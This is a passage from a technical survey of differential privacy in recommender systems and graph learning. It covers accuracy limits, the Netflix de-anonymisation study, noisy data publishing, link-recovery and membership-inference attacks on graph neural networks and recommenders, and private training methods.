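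Machanavajjhala and colleagues define accuracy as the expected value of a recommendation divided by the value of the best one. By their formula, accuracy for Fay can be at most about 5% at ε = 0.5 and 94% at ε = 1. If she had 100 friends, ε = 0.5 would not meaningfully limit accuracy. In general, accurate recommendations require an ε of at least roughly ln n divided by the user's number of links, where n is the number of people in the network. People with few links, who most need recommendations, therefore face the worst trade-off between accuracy and leakage. Hiding a whole person is harder, because changing the links of two people can turn the worst candidate into the best. In a network of a million people, accurate recommendations would then require an ε of about 7.

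They tested the bound on votes among 7,115 Wikipedia users and on a Twitter sample of 96,403 users. On Twitter at ε = 1, no method could exceed 3% accuracy for 95% of users, and the exponential mechanism's accuracy was below 1% for 98% of them. Even at ε = 3, the bound was below 30% for 79% of users. The Wikipedia network has more links per person and allowed higher accuracy, but at ε = 0.5 the bound was still below 40% for at least half of its users.

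A similar argument applies to a graph learned from ratings. Suppose a system ranks 10,000 films by how many of Fay's ten neighbours have watched them. Ten new ratings can put any film at the top, as long as her neighbours stay the same. If ten films are good choices, the formula limits accuracy to about 15% at ε = 0.5. With 50 neighbours, the limit almost disappears. A larger neighbourhood therefore makes privacy easier, although it may include people whose tastes are less like hers.

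Dropping the third premise weakens the bound only slightly, but the bound need not apply to a system that draws on more people. The private item covariances of Mironov and McSherry and the film embeddings of Chien and colleagues combine ratings from thousands of users, so changing a few ratings cannot make a poor film the best choice for Fay.

Other systems do not assume that every link is sensitive. Müllner and colleagues cite a 2014 proposal by Xin and Jaakkola in which some users agree to make their ratings public, and the system uses these to keep recommendations accurate for everyone else. Chen, Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 system that lets users mark which of their ratings are sensitive. Machanavajjhala and colleagues suggest that purchases might need protection while friendships do not, but expect that their proof could be adapted to cover only the sensitive links.

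## Publishing noisy ratings so that others can learn the graph

A company can also publish its ratings and let others build graphs from them. Netflix did this in October 2006, when it offered a $1 million prize for better film recommendations. It removed the names and released the dated ratings that Mironov and McSherry later used to test their recommender. Netflix told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and altered the ratings.

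Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that an attacker who knows very little about a subscriber can find that person's record. They estimated that the release covered almost one in eight subscribers, and they found no significant changes to the ratings. Their result is a large part of why researchers now look for safer ways to publish such data.

### How a few ratings identify a subscriber

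The program compares what the attacker knows about the target with every published record. A record scores points for each known film if its rating and date are close to the ones the attacker remembers, and rarely rated films count for more. The program reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could uniquely identify 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to identify 68%. In the second case, the attacker still needed about 3 bits of further information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates, compared with 19 bits for an attacker who knew nothing about the target.

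Although many people share any single rating, very few share several. Suppose no stranger's record matches more than 10% of the target's ratings and dates. If the attacker knows eight of them, picked at random, the chance that a given stranger matches all eight is at most one in 100 million. Among 480,189 records, the expected number of false matches is below 0.005. The real data were at least this favourable to the attacker, since most records had no close match in the dataset.

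Publishing only a sample gave little protection. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again, it usually found no match, so an attacker can also learn whether someone is in the sample. Using public profiles on the Internet Movie Database, they identified the Netflix records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences. They point out that the harm can last, because a person who later opens an account under a new name can be identified if they mention the same films.

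Small random changes to the ratings would not have stopped the attack. The program tolerates mistakes in the attacker's memory, and an altered rating has the same effect as such a mistake.

### Noise that other people can subtract

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Structure Learning with Privacy Guarantees for Open Graph Data*, propose adding noise that hides individual entries but leaves the relationships between columns recoverable. The publisher subtracts each column's average from its entries, adds independent normal noise with variance σ² to every cell, and releases the noisy table and σ. Anyone can then compute the table's covariance matrix, subtract σ² from each diagonal entry and apply the graphical lasso to get a sparse graph.

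Earlier private versions of the graphical lasso, such as one by Wang, Huai and Xu in 2018, add noise to the covariance matrix or during the fitting, so whoever holds the raw data must compute that matrix or do the fitting. If the holder publishes a noisy table of ratings instead, outsiders can do both steps themselves and can also use the data for other purposes.

The subtraction works because independent noise raises the variance of every column by σ² but leaves the covariance between two columns unchanged on average. If nobody subtracted it, the graph would contain false links. Suppose films A, B and C form a chain, in which A and C are related only through B. The precision matrix has 1 on its diagonal, 0.5 for each pair of neighbours and 0 for the two ends. Noise with a variance of 0.5 has the following effect:

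| | Original | With noise | After subtracting 0.5, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of A and of C | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Variance of B | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Covariance of A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precision entry for A–B and B–C | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Precision entry for A–C | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

The noise halves the real links and creates a false one between A and C. This happens because the noisy column for B is an imperfect record of B, so it no longer explains all of the covariance between the two ends. Subtracting 0.5 from the three variances restores the original covariance matrix, and inverting that matrix gives a zero for A–C again. (The last two entries in the right-hand column come from inverting the average matrix.)

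In a real dataset the noise cancels only approximately. If the data are normally distributed and 1,000 people have rated the films, the standard error of the covariance between A and C is 0.050 without added noise and 0.065 with it. The publisher would need 70% more people to bring the error back down to 0.050.

Guo and colleagues call their method unbiased, but they prove this only for the function that the graphical lasso maximises. The estimated graph can still be biased, because inverting a matrix does not average out its errors. Subtracting σ² can also leave a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which a true covariance matrix never has. The graphical lasso then has a solution only if its penalty is large enough.

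### The test on film ratings

Guo and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen pair with no link. Random guessing gives 0.5. They expressed the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 40 dB, the noise's standard deviation is 1% of the typical size of the data. At 20 dB it is 10%, and at 10 dB about 32%.

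| Dataset | No noise | 40 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Small power grid | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Brain scans | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The ordinary graphical lasso automatically scores 1.00 on the brain scans, because Guo and colleagues had no true graph for them and used its own result as the standard.

The MovieLens result is weak evidence that the method copes with noise. The noise seems to barely reduce the graph's accuracy, but the graph was not very accurate to begin with, since it ranked a true link above a false one only about two times in three. The ten runs at each noise level also gave identical scores, apart from differences in the sixteenth decimal place. Fresh random noise should make the runs differ at least slightly, as it did for the brain scans.

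### Why the stated ε cannot cover the published ratings

Guo and colleagues give an ε of 0.40 for MovieLens at 40 dB, a value that would mean strong protection. The latest version of the paper repeats this figure, but simple arithmetic shows it cannot apply to the published ratings.

Even if every rating were five stars, noise of 1% would have a standard deviation of only 0.05 stars. Anyone could remove it by rounding each rating to the nearest whole star. Rounding gives the wrong answer only if the noise exceeds half a star, or ten standard deviations, which happens less than once in 10²² ratings. Centring the columns doesn't stop anyone from removing the noise, because the possible values in each column are still one star apart.

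Guo and colleagues suggest whole-number noise for data such as ratings. At this setting, the noise is nonzero with a probability below one in 10⁸⁶, so the publisher would in effect release the original ratings.

With continuous noise, changing a rating from one star to five shifts the published number by 80 standard deviations of the noise. The exact formula for normal noise gives an ε of about 3,500 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Reducing ε to 0.40 by the common rule would require noise with a standard deviation of about 48 stars.

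The privacy proof bounds only what one entry of the noisy covariance matrix reveals about one rating. The noisy rating reveals much more, and Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the noisy ratings too. A guarantee for the noisy ratings would cover any covariance computed from them, but the reverse does not hold. The bound on one entry also does not cover the whole matrix, because changing one rating affects that film's covariance with every other film.

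The figure of 0.40 is also too low for a single covariance entry. The proof uses Gaussian differential privacy, which describes a guarantee by a number μ. It means that telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a standard normal distribution from the same distribution shifted by μ. Guo and colleagues convert μ into ε and δ with the formula

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

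where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. But they calculate the values of ε in their results differently, by dividing the sensitivity of a covariance entry by the noise in a single rating, and they state no δ.

For ratings from one to five stars and 6,040 users, they calculate the sensitivity of a covariance entry as 2 × 4²/6,040, or 0.0053. An ε of 0.40 therefore implies noise of about 0.013 stars in each rating. Averaging over 6,040 users reduces the noise in a covariance entry to about 0.0003. The sensitivity should be compared with this smaller noise, which gives a μ of about 17 and an ε of about 210 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This assumes that every user has rated every film. If blank cells were counted as zeros, less noise would reach the covariances of rarely rated films, and ε would be higher.

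Their separate theorem for whole-number noise gives an ε of about 380 on similar assumptions, but its proof has two gaps:

- It treats the sum of thousands of noise terms as if their spread added up in the usual way. At 40 dB practically every term is zero, so the sum is zero as well.
- It treats one step as harmless further processing, although that step uses the raw ratings again.

The formula also divides by the smallest absolute value in the data, so it gives no finite ε if blank cells count as zeros.

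Guo and colleagues say that their noise also hides whether two items are linked in the true graph. But if it did, other people could not recover the graph from the noisy ratings.

### What a real guarantee would cost

To hide each star rating at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the publisher would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 19 stars to every cell, by the common rule. With 6,040 users, the error in each covariance would be about 4.8, which is more than the largest possible covariance of 4 for ratings from one to five stars. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 14 million users. A company willing to build the graph itself can get far better accuracy by adding the noise to the item matrix.

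Publishing only who watched what requires less noise than publishing ratings, because each cell has just two possible values. A publisher can apply randomised response to every possible link in the user-item graph, reporting the truth 73% of the time at ε = 1. In a dataset the size of Netflix's, this would keep about 73 million of the 100 million real links and add about 2.3 billion false ones.

Esfandiari and colleagues measure the damage by Jaccard similarity, the number of links that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in either. In this example it is 3%. Their formula implies that randomised response reaches a similarity of 50% only if e^ε is at least the number of possible links divided by the number of real ones. For the Netflix data, ε must be at least 4.4. For a graph with one real link in every 10,000 possible ones, it must be at least about 9.2, although they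 give the figure as "higher than 10".

If the number of items each user has stays fixed while the catalogue grows, the required ε rises with the logarithm of the catalogue's size, m. For example, with 200 items per user, reaching 50% similarity takes an ε of 3.9 for a catalogue of 10,000 items and 8.5 for a million.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that other methods cannot escape this growth under pure edge-level privacy, which on a user-item graph hides one rating. The argument has four steps:

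1. A method that reproduces the graph well must publish a typical real link with a fairly high probability.
2. If that link is removed from the data, the probability of publishing it can fall by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. The removed link is now just one of the billions of absent ones. When the graph is random, the method cannot treat it differently from the rest, so it must publish all of them at a similar rate.
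4. Unless e^ε is large, the false links outnumber the real ones and the published graph is no longer similar to the original.

For a graph with one real link in 10,000, the argument shows that any pure method that guarantees 50% similarity for every graph needs an ε of at least 6.4. At the density of the Netflix data, the minimum is 1.7.

The data can still be used to learn an item graph, despite the low similarity between individual links, because anyone who knows the error rate can correct for it when adding up many users. With randomised response at ε = 1, the estimated co-count of two films with 50,000 viewers each would have an error of about 700, so their link would be clearly visible if they had 10,000 viewers in common. Gaussian noise on every cell led to an error of about 16,300 in the earlier comparison, so randomised response is a much better choice for yes-or-no data.

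Links to rare items are still hard to find. When somebody searches 17,770 films for the strongest link to a given film, chance alone typically produces a co-count of around 2,600, so real links supported by fewer people than that can't be distinguished from false ones. The privacy guarantee also covers only one viewing at a time.

Esfandiari and colleagues propose smooth k-anonymity as an alternative to differential privacy. Their method puts users into groups of at least k and publishes the same record for everyone in a group. The record includes an item only if at least half the group has it. With k = 8, the method achieved a Jaccard similarity of 71% on a large private dataset of users and their interests.

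This preserves far more links, but an attacker who can place Ann in a group has good reason to think that she has each item in the group's record. If all eight members have an item, the attacker is certain to be right. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that k-anonymity fails on data like Netflix's, where any combination of ratings can identify someone. Esfandiari and colleagues accept that k-anonymity is vulnerable to some attacks, but consider it more protective in practice than differential privacy with a very large ε.

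### Publishing the links without the ratings

If outsiders need only the graph, the data holder can learn it privately and keep the ratings secret. Zhang, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *Privately Learning Markov Random Fields*, calculate how many people's data this takes. Their main example is the Ising model, which does for yes-or-no data roughly what a precision matrix does for normal data. If zᵢ is +1 when a person has watched film i and −1 otherwise, the model gives a row of the ratings matrix a probability proportional to

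exp(Σ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ θᵢzᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of films and the second over single films. Two films have a link if Aᵢⱼ is not zero, and θᵢ reflects how popular film i is. The neighbouring datasets differ in one row, so on a ratings matrix the guarantee is person-level.

For p films, the number of people needed grows as follows:

| Guarantee | To find the links | To find the links and their strengths |
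|---|---|---|
| None | log p | log p |
| ε with a small δ | log p | √p |
| Concentrated differential privacy | √p | √p |
| Pure (δ = 0) | At least p | At least p |

Concentrated differential privacy is intermediate in strength and suits Gaussian noise. When a catalogue grows from 1,000 films to a million, log p only doubles, while √p grows 32-fold and p grows 1,000-fold. Finding the links while allowing a small δ is therefore the only private version of the task that needs only a little more data for very large catalogues.

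Learning only which links exist still takes relatively few people because a list of links can be exactly right, whereas a strength is always an estimate. The data holder can divide the people into groups, learn a graph from each group and find the most common graph. One person can change the result for only one group. If one graph comes up far more often than any other, the data holder can publish it unchanged after a noisy check of the margin, and δ covers the small chance that the check goes wrong. This method takes more people than learning the graph without privacy, by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε.

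Strengths differ slightly from group to group, so no single answer is best. The data holder must add noise to the strengths, and the noise grows with their number.

Pure differential privacy rules out the group method because every possible graph must have some chance of being the output. If Netflix's 17,770 films form 8,885 separate pairs, and each pair may or may not be linked, there are 2^8,885 possible graphs. Replacing all n people in the data, one at a time, can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(nε). A method that usually finds the right graph must therefore give each of these graphs a probability of roughly e^(−nε) or more, whatever the data. Since the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, n must be at least about 6,200 at ε = 1. Netflix had far more subscribers than that, so this limit alone would not have stopped it from publishing a graph.

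The positive result is less practical than the table suggests. Its formula for the number of people needed includes a factor of e^(14λ). Each film has a total, which is the absolute value of its θ plus the absolute strengths of its links, and λ is the largest of these totals. A film that only 1% of people have watched has a θ of about −2.3 even if it has no links, so the factor is at least about 10¹⁴, far more than the number of people on Earth.

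The formula gives a number of people that is sure to be enough, and the method may work with far fewer. But Zhang and colleagues have not shown that the method can find links between rare films in a real catalogue. The privacy guarantee holds even if the Ising model describes the data badly.

### Hiding the network from people who see its signals

Other researchers have studied the reverse problem, in which the network is secret and the published data depend on it. In a power grid, for example, the wiring determines how customers' electricity use affects the voltages at different points. An operator may have to publish the voltages without revealing the wiring, because knowing the wiring could help someone plan an attack.

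Campbell, Scaglione and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Network Parameters from a System Identification Perspective*, ask whether noise that already protects the customers can protect the grid too. They describe the network by a matrix S, called a graph shift operator, which may simply record which points have a link. A graph filter turns the inputs x into the outputs y by mixing each point's value with those of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on:

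y = (h₀I + h₁S + h₂S² + …)x.

The outputs of two customers can reveal whether they are connected in the network. Suppose their inputs are independent random numbers with the same variance and an average of zero. If a line connects them, each output also includes a tenth of the other customer's input, which gives the two outputs a correlation of 0.20 instead of zero. With 20 observations, the sampling error is about 0.22, so an observer can hardly tell whether the line exists. With 1,000 observations, the error is about 0.03 and the line is obvious.

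Making the inputs ten times as noisy would not change the correlation, so it would not hide the line any better. Campbell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for larger networks. Some noise is needed because the real consumption data would otherwise reveal the network, but beyond a moderate amount, the protection depends mainly on the structure of the noise and the filter. It is strongest when the noise is about equally large in every direction and the filter treats all patterns in the inputs alike.

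They tested this on a random network with seven points and 20 observations. The filter was (I − 0.01S)⁻¹, which changes the size of any input pattern by less than 8% in an unweighted network of that size. The network therefore had little influence on the outputs, which makes this an easy case for privacy.

*When Do Differentially Private Inputs Protect Graph Shift Operators?* (Campbell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates the leak to the filter's zeros, the values at which its polynomial equals zero. The leak is larger when a zero lies close to the eigenvalues of S. Suppose a change to the network moves one eigenvalue from 1.0 to 1.1. If the filter has a zero at 1.2, the distance between them halves, and so does the filter's response at that eigenvalue. If the zero is at 10, the response changes by only about 1%.

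The observer in this analysis knows the filter, the distribution of the inputs and which output belongs to which point. The privacy loss grows with every release, and an observer who sees enough releases can identify the network unless another candidate network produces exactly the same distribution of outputs. In a simulated network of financial exposures, the observer could recover the whole network only when the privacy budget was large.

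These guarantees protect the network but don't automatically protect the people whose behaviour created it. In the 2025 analysis, two networks are neighbours if they differ in one link, but one new rating can change thousands of links in an item graph. The 2026 version allows many links to change at once, as long as the total change stays within a set limit. To use it to hide ratings, a company would have to set that limit high enough to cover all the changes one rating could cause.

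## Recommenders and neural networks trained on a relationship graph

A company can keep its relationship graph secret and release only the predictions of a neural network trained on it. The predictions depend on which nodes are linked, so someone who sees enough predictions can sometimes work out the links.

### How a graph neural network mixes neighbours' data

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, called its features. For a person, these might include their age and the artists they like. In each layer, the network averages or adds up the lists of a node and its neighbours, then transforms the result with a function that it adjusts during training. After two layers, a node's list also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. The network uses the final lists to make predictions, such as which category a node belongs to. Recommenders such as LightGCN apply this method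 to the user-item graph, where each link means that a person viewed or bought an item.

Suppose four people each have a number: Ann 0.9, Ben 0.5, Cai 0.3 and Dee 0.1. Ann is linked to Ben, and Cai is linked to Dee. Ben's number starts out closer to Cai's than to Ann's, but after one round of averaging between linked people, Ann and Ben both have 0.7, while Cai and Dee both have 0.2. An observer who sees only these results and assumes that people with similar numbers are linked gets both links right.

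If Cai had started at 0.9 and Dee at 0.5, all four would have ended at 0.7, and the observer couldn't have told who was linked to whom. Similar outputs can come from a link or from people who were already alike.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* that an attacker who relies on similarity can perfectly reconstruct a sparse graph, in which each node has few links, as the graph grows. The attack fails on dense graphs, which they simulated by dividing nodes into groups and making the chance of a link between two nodes depend on their groups. In a group of 1,000 where half of all pairs are linked, the neural network computes each member's numbers by averaging over about 500 others. All members therefore end up with nearly the same numbers, whether or not they are linked.

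### Recovering every link

An attacker who can change the network's inputs has a stronger method, which is to measure how much each person's input affects everyone else's output and guess that the pairs with the largest effects are linked. Suppose Ann is linked to Ben and Ben to Cai, and the network twice averages each person's number with those of the people they are linked to. Raising Ann's number by 1 then raises Ben's final number by 0.28 and Cai's by 0.17, and doesn't affect anyone more than two steps away.

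Fu and Chen (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, used both methods to reconstruct whole parts of a graph. They trained a two-layer neural network to classify nodes in several graphs, including Cora, a citation graph of scientific papers, and a graph from the music service Last.fm. They tried to recover all the links among 100 chosen nodes. The attacker knew the nodes' features and the exact number of links, and could query the neural network without limit.

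They scored each attack by the Jaccard similarity between the real and reconstructed links. The influence attack scored 100% on Cora, Last.fm and a third dataset, so it recovered every link. The similarity attacks scored between 17% and 28%. The attacker guesses exactly as many links as really exist, so a score of 28% means that about 44% of the guesses were right.

The influence attack requires more access than most outsiders have. In Fu and Chen's version, the attacker changes a node's neighbourhood and measures the effect on the outputs. A shop's customer can add purchases to their own account but can't edit other people's.

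### Membership inference against recommenders

Most attacks on recommenders have a different goal. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the system's training data. If the system recommends medical treatments, learning that someone's record was used suggests that the person is a patient.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) was the first such study. The attacker sees a person's past choices and the items recommended to that person, and measures how much the two differ. The attacker learns what difference to expect for members by training a "shadow" recommender on similar data whose members are known. When the attacker knew the real system's algorithm and had data from the same source, the AUC reached 0.987 for one recommender trained on Amazon music ratings. On Last.fm data, the AUC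 against an item-based recommender was 0.929, and it fell to 0.827 when the shadow recommender used a different algorithm from the real system's.

In *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a shadow recommender. Their attacker opens an empty account and notes the popular items the system recommends to it. If the target's recommendations are closer to the target's own history than to the popular items, the attacker concludes that the target is a member. The attacker still needs the target's history and recommendations, and some ratings data to measure how similar items are.

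The attack was 62% to 99% accurate across five recommenders, where guessing would give 50%. The tests used film ratings from MovieLens and data on beauty products from Amazon and groceries from the retailer Ta-feng. Against an item-based recommender, the attack identified 61% of members on MovieLens and wrongly flagged 2.5% of non-members. On the grocery data, it identified 96% of members with no false alarms.

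These results are weaker evidence of leaks from training data than they seem, because in both studies the recommender gave members personal recommendations and everyone else the most popular items. The attack therefore detects whether the system personalises its recommendations for someone. If a non-member gets exactly the same list as the empty account, the attack can't misclassify that person as a member, which would explain why there were no false alarms on two of the three datasets.

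Zhang and colleagues' defence supports this reading. They did not change the trained model, but gave non-members a random selection from a larger set of popular items. This reduced the attack's performance by more than 12%, 33% and 41% for the three recommenders they tested.

Chi and colleagues suggest differentially private training as a defence but did not test it. It might not help much, because a recommender like Mironov and McSherry's still uses each person's own exact ratings. Anyone who sees a person's recommendations could therefore tell that they are based on that person's tastes.

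He, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, that two people with similar histories may get similar recommendations even if the training data include only one of them. A fair test should therefore compare members with similar non-members and account for how the system treats each group.

Their survey also shows that the field has widened. Some attackers now look for a single purchase or social link, which can reveal more than the fact that someone uses a service. Others target systems in which users' devices share model updates instead of raw data. In recommenders based on large language models, a person's history may be in the prompt instead of the training data, so noise added during training would not protect it.

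### Noise in the gradients

The most widely used method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Training normally proceeds in small steps, each based on gradients, which show how to change the model's settings to reduce its error on each example. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for each example in a small batch.
2. Scale down any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
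3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

A privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss over all the training steps. The guarantee protects whatever counts as one training example, which in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* is one interaction, such as a rating. The average MovieLens user in that study has 138 ratings after filtering, so the guarantee hides less than 1% of a typical user's record at a time.

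The study measured ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the top ten recommendations are in the ideal order. A neural recommender called NCF lost less than 10% of its ranking quality when ε was about 1. On MovieLens, it scored about 0.6 even when ε was about 0.1. The study notes that NCF does well by heavily favouring popular items, and an item's popularity can still be detected through noise that would hide individual tastes. NCF also recommended a narrower range of items when trained privately.

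In a graph neural network, a person's data affect their neighbours' gradients as well as their own, so limiting the size of each gradient doesn't limit that person's total effect. If nobody has more than ten neighbours, a two-layer network uses one person's data in up to 111 gradients: the person's own, ten for neighbours and 100 for neighbours' neighbours. To hide all of a person's data, the noise must be large enough to mask their combined effect on all these gradients.

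Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Signed Graph Learning with Differential Privacy*, reduce this number by limiting how many paths the program follows from each node and how long they can be. Their method protects a node and all its links in graphs that record both friendly and hostile relationships. The program infers indirect relationships from chains of links, on the principle that an enemy's enemy is a friend, so one wrong link would spoil every inference along the chain. The researchers therefore add noise to the gradients instead of the links. They report better predictions than earlier private methods and stronger resistance to link recovery.

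Noisy gradients protect only what the model learns during training. If a graph neural network averages neighbours' exact data when it makes predictions, a change in Ann's data still changes Ben's output, so the influence attack would work as before.

### Noise on the neighbour sums

GAP adds Gaussian noise to the sums over each node's neighbours to protect any single link. Wu and colleagues confirmed, in theory and in experiments, that this kind of noise weakens similarity attacks.

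Nodes with few links lose the most accuracy. Suppose each node has a list of 16 numbers, scaled to a length of at most 1, and the model sums the lists of each node's neighbours. One link changes two nodes' sums by at most 1 each, so the L2 sensitivity is √2. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the common rule adds noise with a standard deviation of 6.9 to every number, which gives the noise in the whole list a typical length of 27. The average paper in Cora has about four neighbours, so its sum has a length of at most 4, and even at ε = 7 the noise has a typical length of 3.8. The same noise would hardly matter for a node with 1,000 similar neighbours.

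Fu and Chen tested GAP and five other methods at ε = 7, all with edge-level privacy. The table shows four of them, with the influence attack's Jaccard score and the share of nodes that the network classified correctly:

| Method | Where the noise goes | Attack, Cora | Accuracy, Cora | Attack, Last.fm | Accuracy, Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 83% | 100% | 82% |
| EdgeRand | Every possible link | 96% | 74% | 99% | 70% |
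| Eclipse | Strengths of the graph's main patterns | 30% | 72% | 21% | 74% |
| PrivGraph | Links within and between communities | 13% | 44% | 14% | 47% |
| GAP | Neighbour sums | 1% | 59% | 4% | 68% |

They conclude that none of the methods is satisfactory and compare GAP's 59% on Cora to random guessing between two options. That comparison is too harsh because Cora has seven categories, but losing 24 percentage points at such a large ε is still a poor result.

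Fu and Chen propose training on a synthetic graph that contains none of the real links. Their program, PGR, starts with no links and adds one at a time, choosing those that best help the new network reproduce the original network's predictions. Accuracy fell by at most 0.1%, and much less of the graph leaked. But the basic version has no formal guarantee, and an attacker can infer from each link in the synthetic graph that the real graph has no link there. They tested an attacker who exploits this and found that it helped very little. They also describe a version with edge-level differential privacy, which combines PGR with an existing private method.

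### Noise on the links before training

EdgeRand applies randomised response to every possible link and trains the network on the result. At ε = 7, it records only about one pair in 1,100 incorrectly. The Cora citation graph has 2,708 papers and therefore about 3.7 million pairs, so this adds around 3,300 false links to the 5,278 real ones, enough to reduce accuracy. A group of 100 papers has only 4,950 pairs, so the noise adds just four or five false links among them. An attacker who already knows which group to study therefore sees its links almost unchanged.

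With a smaller ε, false links soon outnumber real ones. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeRefine*, try to remove them in four steps:

1. The data holder applies randomised response to all possible links and sends the noisy graph to a server.
2. The server calculates how much each pair's neighbours overlap and sorts the pairs into bins by this measure.
3. In each bin, it estimates the chance that a pair has a real link.
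4. It keeps a small number of the most likely links. Most come from pairs reported as linked, and the rest from pairs reported as unlinked.

The reported accuracy changes little with ε. With one type of network, it was 75–76% on Cora for every ε from 0.5 to 3.5, roughly 90% of the accuracy without noise. On AMAP, a graph of Amazon products that people buy together, it was about 86–89%.

This stability probably doesn't mean that the method preserves the graph. By default, the method keeps only 1% as many links as the original graph had. That leaves 52 links for the 2,708 papers in Cora, so at least 96% of the papers have no neighbours, and the network must be classifying them by their own features, such as the words they contain. In a separate test at ε = 2, raising the share of links from 1% to 50% lowered accuracy on Cora from 75% to 66%. The method should therefore be compared with a network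 that uses no links.

The guarantee also has a small gap, because the server uses the exact number of real links to decide how many to keep. If the original graph has 5,300 links, it keeps 53, and if one of those links is missing, it keeps 52. Differential privacy doesn't allow one link to change the output with certainty. Adding a little noise to the count would fix this and would barely reduce accuracy.

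AMAP has a larger limitation because its links come from purchases. One purchase can affect many links, so hiding a single link between products does not hide the purchase.

### Noise on users' features

Some systems protect the features and leave the links exposed. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PPGNN, in which each user adds noise to their own features before sending them to a server that already has the links between users. Users can choose their level of privacy. The method also randomises the chosen level, because a strong preference for privacy can itself be revealing.

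The guarantee covers all of one user's features together, which requires a lot of noise. One of the test datasets has 7,624 Last.fm users and 7,842 features, based on the artists they like. Each feature's true value lies between −1 and 1. With ε = 1 for a user's features, the program picks one feature at random, reports it as either +16,970 or −16,970, and reports the rest as zero. These reports are correct on average, but each feature's reported value has a standard deviation of about 190. Averaging over all 7,624 users would still leave a standard deviation of about 2.2.

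The server reduces the noise by averaging over neighbours several steps away. It gives more weight to users who chose weaker privacy, because their data contain less noise. Users who chose stronger privacy therefore have less influence on the predictions. PPGNN's reported accuracy is close to that of a non-private network in several settings, but part of this accuracy may come from the links, which the server sees exactly.

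Zhang, Huang and colleagues designed GERAI, a recommender that makes users' gender, age and occupation harder to infer. It randomises users' features and, because film choices alone can reveal a trait, also adds noise to the function minimised during training.

### Who bears the cost

*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs* compares adding noise to the data with adding noise during training for four recommenders, using MovieLens and Yelp business reviews. It defines popular items as the 20% chosen most often. Popular items make up less than half of a "niche" user's history and more than 85% of a "blockbuster" user's.

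Niche users got the least accurate recommendations from every recommender on both datasets. This is partly because their tastes are harder to predict even without privacy. But for two of the recommenders, adding privacy also reduced accuracy most for niche users. Nearly all the improvement from relaxing the privacy settings came from better rankings of popular items, while rankings of unpopular items stayed poor at every ε.

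With strong privacy, noise in training generally reduced popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items. The study attributes this to lower accuracy, since the noise makes the model worse at distinguishing popular items from unpopular ones. With weak privacy, two of the recommenders gave niche users items that were, on average, more than 3.5 times as popular as those in their own histories. Noise in the data left the bias mostly unchanged.

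Of the two placements, noise in the data was more accurate in four of the eight combinations of recommender and dataset, and its accuracy depended less on ε. However, the comparison may not be fair, because the paper gives a formula for adding false choices to people's records but also says that it perturbs only positive feedback. If the program only deletes real choices, every choice left in the data is certainly real, and no finite ε applies. This would also explain the stable accuracy, because the formula never deletes more than about half of a person's choices. Full randomised response on MovieLens at ε = 1 would keep about 101 of an average user's 138 choices and add about 840 false ones.

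A company could instead train the recommender normally and add noise to the final lists, an option the study describes but does not test. Each new list would use up more of the privacy budget, whereas after private training the company can produce any number of lists without further privacy loss for the other people in the data.

Private training can also be slow. On Yelp, each pass through the data took NCF 28 seconds without privacy and 21 minutes with DP-SGD.

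### What attacks can prove about a guarantee

Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do. If an attack wrongly flags a share f of non-members, it can correctly find at most e^ε · f + δ of the members. At ε = 1 and f = 2.5%, the limit is about 7%. Chi and colleagues found 61% of members at that false-alarm rate, which is possible only if ε was at least 3.2 for everything the attacker saw.

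The number of people tested limits how large an ε an attack can demonstrate. If an attack makes no false alarms among 1,000 non-members, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if the attack also identifies every member, the test shows only that ε is at least about 5.8.

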